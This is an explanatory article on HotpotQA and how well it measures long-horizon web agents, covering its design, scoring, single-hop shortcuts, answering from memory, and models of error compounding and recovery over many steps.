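# HotpotQA and the measurement of long-horizon web agents

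## What does HotpotQA ask for, and what does a web agent do?

HotpotQA is a collection of 112,779 questions with short answers, published in 2018 by researchers from American and Canadian universities and Google. The answers come from Wikipedia, and most of the questions need facts from two articles. Each link in such a chain of facts is called a hop, and a question that needs at least two hops is called a multi-hop question. The collection began as a test for programs that read text and pick out an answer. Since 2022 it has also been a common test for language models that do their own searching. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for training search agents and uses about 90,000 HotpotQA questions as training data.

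A web agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, a page visit or a click, and reads the result before choosing the next. Each action is one step, and some web tasks take dozens. Critics argue that HotpotQA is a weak test of how an agent will perform on these longer tasks because its questions require only short chains of reasoning.

### How the questions came about

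In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted multi-hop questions, which a reader cannot answer from one paragraph. They thought the large question sets of the time fell short. Some had questions that a single sentence could usually answer, and others were built from databases of facts, whose layout limited what people could ask. Asking people to write a multi-hop question about a few arbitrary paragraphs did not work either, because most paragraphs have too little in common.

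The HotpotQA team used Wikipedia's links to find pairs of paragraphs that could support a question. They built a graph of the English articles, with an arrow from article *a* to article *b* whenever the opening paragraph of *a* links to *b*. The subject of *b* can then serve as a bridge. For instance, to say when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader must first identify him as Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. Some articles, such as those on countries, make poor bridges because they receive links from everywhere and share little with the pages that link to them. The team therefore kept only the categories of article that had yielded sensible questions in a manual check. Crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the opening paragraphs of two linked articles and wrote a question that needed both.

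For roughly a quarter of the questions, the team drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as basketball players or mountains, instead of following links. Workers then wrote questions comparing the two. Some of these have a yes-or-no answer, because a reader can tell which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is British from just one of the two articles, but needs both to tell whether the bands come from the same country. For every question, the worker also marked the sentences that settle the answer, which are called supporting facts.

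The HotpotQA paper gives an example question that asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The first hop is to the opening paragraph on Mother Love Bone, where the solver learns that the frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the scheduled release of "Apple". The second hop is to the opening paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by Malfunkshun. Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", was that band's lead singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun. Five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs count as supporting facts, and the solver has to carry one name from the first paragraph to the second.

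The team sorted the questions by difficulty. Some prolific workers had written mostly questions that one paragraph could answer, and 18,089 of these went into an easy training set. A model that combined the best techniques of 2018 answered another 56,814 correctly and with high confidence, and these also became training data. The development questions (for tuning a system) and the test questions came only from the remainder. A "hard" question in HotpotQA is therefore one that a particular model failed in 2018, not necessarily one that needs a longer chain of reasoning. In inspected samples, 93.3% of the questions the model had solved were truly multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of the development questions. In a sample of 100 hard questions, 42 used a bridge as the Malfunkshun question does, 27 were comparisons, 15 required finding something that fits several descriptions at once, and 6 needed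 only one paragraph.

### Two settings and how they score

HotpotQA tests systems in two settings. In the distractor setting, a system gets ten paragraphs in random order: the two that the crowd worker saw and eight that a keyword search on the question returned. In the full-wiki setting, it gets only the question and must find the two relevant paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, which numbered more than five million.

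Two measures of the answer, exact match and F1, come from an earlier reading test, *SQuAD* (2016). The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first puts both the system's answer and the reference answer into lower case and strips out punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 if they are not. F1 gives credit for overlap. With precision *P* as the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* as the share of the reference's words that the system produced,

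F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The documentation of LlamaIndex, a software library that connects language models to documents, includes a real example in which a system was asked where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The system answered "Greenwich Village", and the reference answer is "Greenwich Village, New York City". Both of the system's words are in the reference, so *P* = 2/2 = 1. The system gave two of the reference's five words, so *R* = 2/5 = 0.4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.57, and exact match is 0, although most people would accept the answer. Yes-or-no questions get no partial credit. The final score is the average over all questions.

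HotpotQA also scores the supporting facts a system cites, and it has a joint F1 computed from the product of the answer and supporting-fact precisions and the product of the two recalls. These scores were meant to reward systems that could show why an answer was right, but they do so imperfectly. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes a system that gave the right answer and cited two sentences, only one of them relevant. Its precision and recall on the supporting facts were both 0.5, so its joint F1 was also 0.5, even though it had left out the sentence that contained the answer and its explanation was useless to a reader.

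The 2018 baseline's scores also show that searching was harder for bridge questions than for comparison questions. When the baseline moved from the distractor setting to the full-wiki setting, its F1 fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions, but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions' wording. A comparison question usually names both of its subjects, so one search on the question's own words can find both pages. A bridge question often leaves the second subject to be discovered, and the baseline searched only once. Later systems could read one page and then search again, which gave them an advantage on bridge questions. On HotpotQA's official leaderboard, the best full-wiki F1 rose from 32.9 in October 2018 to 80.5 in May 2021, and the best distractor score reached 85.0 in 2023. Crowd workers scored about 91 when Yang and colleagues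 compared their answers with those of other workers.

### From a reading test to a loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, turned HotpotQA into a task for agents. They gave a Google language model, PaLM-540B, the question with no paragraphs, and three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page by name and read the first five sentences, look up a word within that page, or finish with an answer. At step *t* the model works from a context

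*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is something it has read and each *a* something it has done, and from this it produces the next action. The innovation of ReAct was to let the model write out thoughts between actions. A thought changes nothing on Wikipedia, but it stays in the context and can steer what follows ("maybe I can search for *x* instead"). On the Malfunkshun question such an agent might search for Mother Love Bone, read of Wood's death, search for Wood, and finish.

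This version of HotpotQA does require a sequence of decisions, and an agent can get them wrong. Yao and colleagues read a sample of 50 failed runs. In 23%, a search had returned nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same actions. In a further 29%, the answer was right but did not exactly match the reference.

Still, the score doesn't measure searching alone. The same model got 29.4% of answers exactly right when it reasoned step by step without access to Wikipedia, and 27.4% when it could search. The search tool was weak by design, and a better one might well have reversed the order. But a model trained on Wikipedia can clearly answer many of these questions from memory. The score also leaves out the supporting facts, the one part of HotpotQA that bears on how a system reached its answer. The ReAct experiments report exact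 match on the answer alone, as do more recent agent papers such as *LifeMem* (2026).

### An agent at work on a longer task

*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner et al., 2025), by contrast, gives agents shopping errands. It has 91 tasks set in four simulated electronics shops, with 4,421 product offers taken from real ones. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest new, white Xbox console with at least 512 gigabytes of storage. It can go to a page, click, type and scroll. It receives a structured text listing of the page's contents, a screenshot, or both.

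The agent might begin with a plan, even if only an implicit one, to visit all four shops and open the individual product pages, because a title may omit the colour or the storage. If it finds a console that fits in the first shop, it has to remember the price and the page's address. By the time it reaches the fourth shop, that offer may be many steps back, followed by long product listings that fill up the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness, which is the software around the model, may provide a scratchpad for recording these details.

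In the third shop, a search for "white Xbox 512GB" returns nothing. The shop may still stock the console, since every shop has its own categories and its own way of writing titles, so the agent needs to revise its method and search more broadly. If the broader search finds a cheaper console that is described as second-hand further down the page, the agent must also revise its conclusion and go back to an earlier candidate.

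The agent must then decide when it has searched each shop well enough to submit, because no page confirms that it has found the cheapest offer. A task counts as complete only if the agent returns every correct offer and no others. GPT-5.4, which took about 25 steps per task on average, completed 54% of the cheapest-product tasks without a scratchpad and 63% with one. On searches for a specific product, it did slightly worse with the scratchpad. Each group has so few tasks that neither difference is strong evidence that a scratchpad helps or hurts.

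When an agent stops deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks, drawn largely from people's real browsing histories, and looked at the runs that earned no credit. In six of Claude Opus 4.6's twelve such runs, the model kept gathering information and never produced the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 tended to stop too early. In four of its seven, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then quit after a few steps with nothing done.

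The HotpotQA agent also plans, remembers, revises and stops, but on a much smaller scale. Its plan has two parts, and it usually needs to remember a name or a date. It can generally stop when the answer appears on the screen, because the answer is a string in a paragraph. An agent asked for the cheapest of all the offers can identify it only by comparing it with the others it has looked at.

### Horizon, validity and two versions of the complaint

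The difference is usually called horizon, which is the length of the chain of dependent steps a task requires. Looking up the opening hours of thirty museums takes many steps, but its horizon is short because a mistake about one museum doesn't affect the next. People measure horizon in steps, in tool calls (steps that use a search or browsing tool) or in the time the task would take a person, which is the measure used by the research organisation METR. These units don't convert neatly. In the Odysseys tests, a step was one call to the model. GPT-5.4 took about two actions per call and Opus 4.6 took exactly one, so the same actions could count as about half as many steps for GPT-5.4. A count taken from a finished run also depends on the agent's efficiency, not only on the task.

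Whether a HotpotQA score is evidence about performance on long-horizon tasks is a question of construct validity, an idea from psychology. A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or, here, skill at browsing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. They warn that when it is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

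Critics of HotpotQA tend to conflate claims about two kinds of validity. A benchmark has content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its score predicts how a system will perform elsewhere. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a closely related test called convergence. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together.

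The weak form of the disputed claim is that HotpotQA tests one part of what a web agent must do, finding and joining a couple of facts, and leaves out much of the rest. The strong form is that people who use HotpotQA scores to choose between web agents, or to judge whether one is ready for long tasks, will often go wrong. One can accept the weak form and reject the strong one, because a test of one part of a job may still provide some information about how well an agent does the whole job.

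The two forms therefore need different evidence. The weak form can be assessed by comparing the tasks, and the shopping errand already provides substantial support for it. The strong form requires scores for the same agents on both short and long tasks. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that, across recent benchmarks, agents do worse as tasks get longer, but this pattern is not enough to establish the strong form. If every agent's score fell by the same proportion, HotpotQA would overstate how good they all are but still rank them correctly.

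Critics seldom specify which form they mean. *LoHoSearch* (2026), which introduces a harder search benchmark, faults HotpotQA and similar benchmarks for "closed-domain settings that do not reflect open-web agent use". This is a complaint about coverage, although it is easy to read it as the stronger claim. Jang and colleagues describe HotpotQA as mainly static text, without sequential decisions or an environment to act in. Their description is accurate for the distractor setting but rather unfair to the version with a search tool. *LifeMem*, by contrast, groups HotpotQA with a simulated shop under "Web Search" and treats both as tests of whether an agent can find information on the web and make decisions based on it.

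Yang and colleagues did not promise this in the 2018 paper. They wanted to test whether a system could reason across documents and explain its answer, at a time when such systems picked spans of text out of paragraphs. They said the full-wiki setting tests multi-hop reasoning "in the wild", but that setting uses a fixed file of opening paragraphs from October 2017. One of them, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, also co-wrote *Odysseys*. If the strong form is true, the problem is how the scores were later used, and the dataset could still be a good test of what it was built to measure.

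## Do HotpotQA questions need two hops at all?

Within a year of HotpotQA's release, two research groups showed that a system could do well on it without joining facts from two paragraphs.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not connect two paragraphs. They trained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to process the question with a single paragraph. For each of the ten paragraphs in the distractor setting, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest such score. This model reached an F1 of 67.08, while the best system in the comparison, as of March 2019, reached 69.76.

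The model also needed little of the question. When the researchers cut each question to five words, starting from the question word ("What is the former name"), F1 fell only to 52.13. The model could often find the answer from just the kind of thing the question asked for.

People could use the same shortcut. Graduate students in language processing answered 200 bridge questions using the paragraph that contained the answer and eight distractors, without the other relevant paragraph. They scored 82.06, about five points lower than a different group who saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37.

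Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored every sentence separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4% for a random pick. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The solver is supposed to go from the family to The Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so matching the words is enough. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and Chen and Durrett note that their test may overstate what a single-hop system could do. The same model found the sentence for 88.0% of questions in SQuAD, where one paragraph is nearly always sufficient. The shortcut therefore worked less often on HotpotQA than on an ordinary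 reading test, but much more often than HotpotQA's design implied.

### Why one paragraph was often enough

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account, and found that only 27 needed both hops. One asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor. The distractors include several universities, so the reader has to find out which one he taught at.

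Another 35 had weak distractors. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Another asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal.

In 26 questions, part of the wording was redundant. One asks which American industrialist, who became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Another 8 were single-hop questions, such as "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?" The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

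These figures seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' estimate that only 6 of 100 sampled questions needed a single paragraph. One reason is that their sample also included comparison questions, but the larger reason is probably that they classified the reasoning a question seems to call for. One of their examples of a multi-hop question asks which former Pittsburgh Pirate was nicknamed "The Cobra". A careful reader would check both the team and the nickname, but looking for the nickname alone is enough to find the right answer, Dave Parker.

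Comparison questions require two hops more often. Min and colleagues classified 45% of them as always needing both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Another 36% may need both. For example, a reader asked whether two titles are both magazines can stop early if the first one isn't. The one-paragraph model did little better than chance on these two groups. It did well only on the 17% answerable from one paragraph, where it scored 70.54.

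The researchers tested whether stronger distractors would make the questions require two hops. For each question, they gathered the 50 most similar Wikipedia paragraphs and used the one-paragraph model to choose the eight that looked most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84 against these new distractors, but rose to 60.10 after they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen the same way. It still read one paragraph at a time, so it can't have recovered by learning to make two hops. Most of the drop had come from the distractors being of an unfamiliar kind, and the questions remained largely answerable from one paragraph. A lower score after a benchmark is repaired therefore doesn't prove that the test now requires the intended skill.

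### From ten paragraphs to all of Wikipedia

The full-wiki setting is closer to what an agent with a search tool faces, and there the one-paragraph model scored only about 38.

About half of this fall from 67 to 39 came from failed searches, and the other half from the difficulty of choosing among 500 paragraphs instead of ten. With 500 paragraphs from a keyword search, the model scored 39.12. Adding the two relevant paragraphs to those 500 raised its score to 53.12. As with the 2018 baseline, a single search often misses the second page of a bridge question. The question about the nature reserve, for example, never mentions bonobos. An agent would normally have to read about the reserve first, so the first hop becomes useful again.

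When an agent searches all of Wikipedia, the 35 questions with weak distractors may well need two hops, since Wikipedia has, for example, many actresses who held government positions. But the 26 with redundant wording and the 8 single-hop ones still need only one hop, whatever else is in the collection. So for an agent, between 27 and 62 of the 100 bridge questions need both hops. The exact number depends on the search tool, because a good one may find the sentence about Delhi directly from the Oberoi question.

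The score of 38 is not good evidence that the questions need two hops either. Most of the other systems in the comparison, including some designed for multi-hop questions, scored between 33 and 41 in the full-wiki setting, and only one did much better, at 48.87. They failed mostly because they didn't find the right pages. The 2019 finding is therefore decisive evidence against the distractor setting as a test of multi-hop reasoning, but much weaker evidence against HotpotQA as a task for agents.

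### Blocking the shortcuts

Two later datasets were designed to require the second hop. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, which combines Wikipedia's text with facts from the Wikidata database. A program takes two linked facts, for instance that the 7th Earl of Exeter's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. It then uses a rule about family relations to ask who the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather was. The program also checks that the first paragraph doesn't contain the final answer. Other questions combine a bridge with a comparison, such as which of two films had the director who was born first.

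A single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA, a modest drop given how carefully the newer dataset was designed. Ho and colleagues also used a single-hop model to sort their 192,606 questions by difficulty. It solved 154,878 of them, so they drew the test set from the rest.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, chained single-hop questions together. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting such a pair, they hid Nujoma's name in the second question and tested whether a trained model could still answer it from ten paragraphs. If it could, the first hop was unnecessary and they dropped the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. They also dropped first questions that a model could answer without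 any paragraphs. They took the distractors from paragraphs that support other questions, so that irrelevant text looked like real evidence.

Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Working through all *k* hops succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ, while the shortcut succeeds with probability *r* however long the chain is. Working through every hop therefore scores better only if *r* < *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, it does better than the shortcut at two hops (0.81) but worse at four (0.66). Longer chains therefore need stricter filters against guessable questions, or they make the shortcut more attractive.

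To compare the three datasets, Trivedi and colleagues trained the same kinds of restricted model on 20,000 questions from each. The table gives F1 on the answers.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that sees one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Most of the shortcuts that worked on HotpotQA fail on MuSiQue. The model that saw only the question did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA, perhaps because answers to questions written from templates are easier to predict.

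None of this makes the task long. About two-thirds of MuSiQue's questions have two hops, and only 8% have four, the maximum. One of the four-hop questions asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. The solver has to identify Marie Antoinette, then her mother Maria Theresa, then Vienna, where Maria Theresa died, and finally the year 1805. It has only three names to remember, and all the evidence is in 20 paragraphs that it receives at the start. It never has to search again under a different name or go back to an earlier candidate, as the agent looking for a cheap Xbox did. The filter removes ways of answering a *k*-hop question in fewer than *k* hops but doesn't change *k*, so even a perfect repair of HotpotQA would produce questions that need only two hops.

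Two hops are not many for current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six laboratories all got every two-hop question right when the evidence was not buried in other text, although each model made only about 24 attempts. The paper treats its hop counts as labels for how the questions were designed, since nobody had shown that a question couldn't be answered from fewer documents. The same caution applies to HotpotQA's "two hops", which may not mean that a question needs two documents.

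### Answering from memory

The shortcuts of 2019 relied on the paragraphs, but a language model can now answer many of the questions without them. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which proposes a new way for websites to serve AI agents, tested gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 HotpotQA questions with no documents and no search. Told to use its own knowledge, the model got 67% right. It got none right on 100 questions from BrowseComp+, a set of obscure puzzles about web pages. With only 100 questions, the true figure for HotpotQA could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the mid-seventies.

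Other figures are lower, partly because the scoring is stricter. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored an exact match of 29.4% and an F1 of 39.7 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with no retrieval. The paper's MuSiQue results are more surprising, with GPT-5 reaching an F1 of 37.6 from the question alone, compared with 4.6 for the question-only model of 2021. Blocking shortcuts in the text, as MuSiQue does, gives little protection against a model that has already learned the facts. *Hi-Q* also reports that GPT-5, while rewriting search queries, often supplied a bridge entity that it had never retrieved. On the Malfunkshun question, an agent that already knows the name Andrew Wood can skip the page about Mother Love Bone and find the answer with a one-hop search.

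Some closed-book accuracy may come from memorizing HotpotQA itself, whose training questions and answers have been public since 2018. A closed-book score can't show whether a model recalled the answer or combined two facts it learned in training. Combining them is a sort of multi-hop reasoning, but neither method involves browsing.

The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let *m* be the share of questions an agent can answer from memory and *s* its success rate on the others, where it has to search. If searching never spoils an answer it already had,

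score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

With retrieved documents, gpt-5-mini scored 86% on the same 100 questions. If *m* = 0.67, then *s* is about 0.58. An agent that knew only 40% of the answers would need an *s* of about 0.77 to reach 86%. The second agent is much better at searching, but both get the same HotpotQA score. The score also rises whenever a new model knows more, even if it searches no better.

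*From Crawled to Published* also compares gpt-5-mini's HotpotQA scores with and without a requirement to search. The model scored 86% when it had to search the live web for every question and answer only from the results. When it could decide for itself whether to search, it gave 32% of its answers from memory with no source, and scored 83%. The difference is within noise, so the score barely depends on whether the agent searched.

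Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not always work. When gpt-5-mini was given an empty set of documents and told to use nothing else, it declined to answer. But when it was given the same instruction and some documents, it answered 34 questions correctly without having all the evidence. In 8 of these, the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. The paper attributes the other 26 to single-hop shortcuts of the kind found in 2019, but the model can answer two-thirds of the questions unaided, so it may not have needed the text in those cases either.

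In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on memory when documents contradict it. They took HotpotQA questions that a model had answered correctly without documents and edited the evidence to support a particular wrong answer. Even when told to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer only 18 to 26% of the time, depending on where it appeared in the text. Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, switched about 53% of the time. Resisting a false page is often desirable, but it also means that when a strong model already knows the answer, the page's content frequently doesn't affect its response. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model read the page.

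Newer evaluations deal with this in several ways. *AgentHop* (2026), a multi-hop test on scientific papers, reports each model's score with and without tools, which at least lets a reader estimate *m*. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) removes questions that agents can answer within three tries without searching. That works for the agents in the study, but the questions will need to be filtered again for later models that know more. *ReSeek* (2025) rewrites existing questions around invented people and places and generates matching documents, so the facts cannot have appeared in any model's training data. However, the agent then searches a small artificial library, which is even further from the open web than Wikipedia is.

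## How long are the searches, and what does length add?

Agents need only a few steps to answer a HotpotQA question. Yao and colleagues stopped their agent after seven steps because allowing more didn't improve its score. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer used all seven. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models to search and allowed four actions per question, enough for three searches and an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to find the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious. Its first search identified Britney Spears, and its second found McComb, Mississippi. It then looked up McComb, which only confirmed the answer.

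Newer tests take much longer. BrowseComp is a 2025 set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check, and LoHoSearch has harder questions of the same kind. The table compares them with HotpotQA, the WebMall shopping errands and the browsing tasks in Odysseys.

| Test | Agent | Unit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PaLM-540B with ReAct | Steps, including the answer | At most 7 |
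| HotpotQA | Search-R1 | Actions, including the answer | At most 4 |
| WebMall | GPT-5.4 | Steps | Mean about 25 |
| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tool calls in correct runs | Mean 35, median 26 |
| LoHoSearch | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tool calls in correct runs | Mean 61, median 59 |
| Odysseys | GPT-5.4 | Model calls, at most 100 | Mean 64 |
| Odysseys | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model calls, at most 100 | Mean 81 |

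These counts are only roughly comparable. The HotpotQA figures are limits that the researchers set, and typical runs are shorter. The tool-call counts from *LoHoSearch* leave out failed runs, whereas the Odysseys counts include them. Jang and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 hit the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks, so its mean would have been higher without the limit. On the remaining tasks it averaged about 69 calls. One tool call on BrowseComp or LoHoSearch can also open several pages, while a single click on Odysseys can use a whole step. Even so, searches on the newer tests are clearly several times longer than those on HotpotQA.

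### Many chances to fail

The simplest model of length assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). The chance of getting *n* steps right is then *p*ⁿ, the same formula as for a chain of hops.

| Steps | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 |
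|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 35 | 17% | 70% |
| 61 | 4% | 54% |
| 81 | 2% | 44% |

The two agents are 8 points apart on a two-step test and 54 points apart on a 35-step test. HotpotQA's thousands of questions would make an 8-point gap easy to detect, but agents also answer some questions from memory, which narrows the gap. If both already knew 67% of the answers, as gpt-5-mini did, they would score 97% and 99% on the two-step test. Faulty reference answers could easily hide a 2-point gap.

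The model also gives the length at which an agent's success rate falls to some level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent with a per-step success rate of *p* = 0.98 drops below 50% overall success at 35 steps, and one with *p* = 0.99 does so at 69 steps. The two agents would score 96% and 98% on a two-step test, so a two-point error in that score can double the predicted horizon.

Sinha and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they asked models to look up and add a series of numbers in a single reply. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 additions and Sonnet about one in 1,900. At those rates, both would score above 99.8% on a test with two additions.

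Under this model, however, short and long tests rank agents in the same order, because an agent with a higher *p* also has a higher *p*ⁿ at every length. The model therefore doesn't support the stronger complaint about HotpotQA, that its scores will often lead people to choose the wrong agent. In principle, a researcher could replace the long test by grouping HotpotQA questions into sets of 17, at two steps each, and giving credit only when an agent answers the whole set correctly. Agents with *p* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.99 would then pass 17% and 71% of the sets, nearly the same as on a 35-step task. A long task can therefore reveal something new only if the model is wrong, for instance because the steps affect one another or because agents can recover from mistakes.

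### Repairing mistakes

Suppose that an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its slips. Its effective success rate per step becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. Over 35 steps, the agent's chance of success rises from 17% to 70%. It would make about 1.4 repairs in such a run, so repairs would add few steps unless each one is long.

A short test could rank agents wrongly if it leaves little room to repair mistakes. Suppose agent A gets 97% of steps right and never repairs a mistake, while agent B gets 95% right and repairs 80% of its mistakes. On a two-step test with no room for repairs, A would succeed 94% of the time and B 90%. On a 35-step task with plenty of room, B would succeed 70% of the time and A 34%. The HotpotQA harnesses are closer to the two-step test. A two-hop question leaves a Search-R1 agent one spare search, which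 is enough to fix one bad query but not to abandon a mistaken line of inquiry and start again.

*r* also depends on how much time the agent has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs in which an agent makes a mistake and keeps working from something false. Suppose the agent has a chance *c* of recovering and a chance *b* of failing for good at each later step. As the task gets longer, the agent's overall chance of recovering, *r*, approaches *c* / (*c* + *b*). With *b* = 0.05, an agent needs *c* = 0.2 for *r* to approach 0.8.

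Agents in practice seem to recover less often than that. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on software, terminal and data analysis tasks, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each run. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. If *r* were 0.305, the agent with *p* = 0.95 would complete 29% of 35-step tasks. But 0.305 is probably too low for ordinary slips, because the annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from every route to a solution.

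Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed the errors. Agents in a terminal tended to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, similarly reports that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them.

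When a shop's search page comes back empty, a web agent can see that it needs another query. But if it overlooks the word "second-hand" in a product description, it may see nothing later that reveals the mistake. A web agent's *r* is therefore likely to vary from task to task, and results from software tasks, where a failed test often exposes an error, may be too optimistic for web agents.

### When steps affect one another

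Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, but struggled when they had to do both and keep the total up to date.

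Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, many models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the researchers planted, the worse the models did. Larger models coped better with length but not with the planted errors. But the planted errors had no effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

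Most current agents reason before they act, so this effect may now matter less. The task is also artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. On more realistic tests, they estimate that a similar pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools, and 33% of failures on WebShop, a simulated shop.

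Reasoning models can also do worse on the same steps when those steps begin a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models shorter and longer versions of the same problem. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared opening steps when the whole task was twice as long. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. An agent's success rate on two-step questions may therefore overstate how often it would get the same two steps right at the start of a longer task.

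Mistakes also tend to cluster. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Part of that ratio may reflect hard tasks, on which agents make more mistakes throughout. For the same overall error rate, clustering makes flawless runs more common. Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong overall and that a wrong step is 12 times more likely after another wrong one. Then a wrong step follows a correct one only 3.2% of the time, and about 32% of 35-step runs contain no mistakes, compared with 17% if mistakes were independent. The other runs contain more mistakes on average, which makes them harder to rescue. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly describes runs that either go well or derail completely, and says that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the derailment.

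In the most direct comparison of short and long tasks, agents did much better on long tasks than *p*ⁿ predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on requests to software services, first one at a time and then in chains. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single requests. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. On average across the agents tested, the prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two and 33 percentage points too low for chains of 20.

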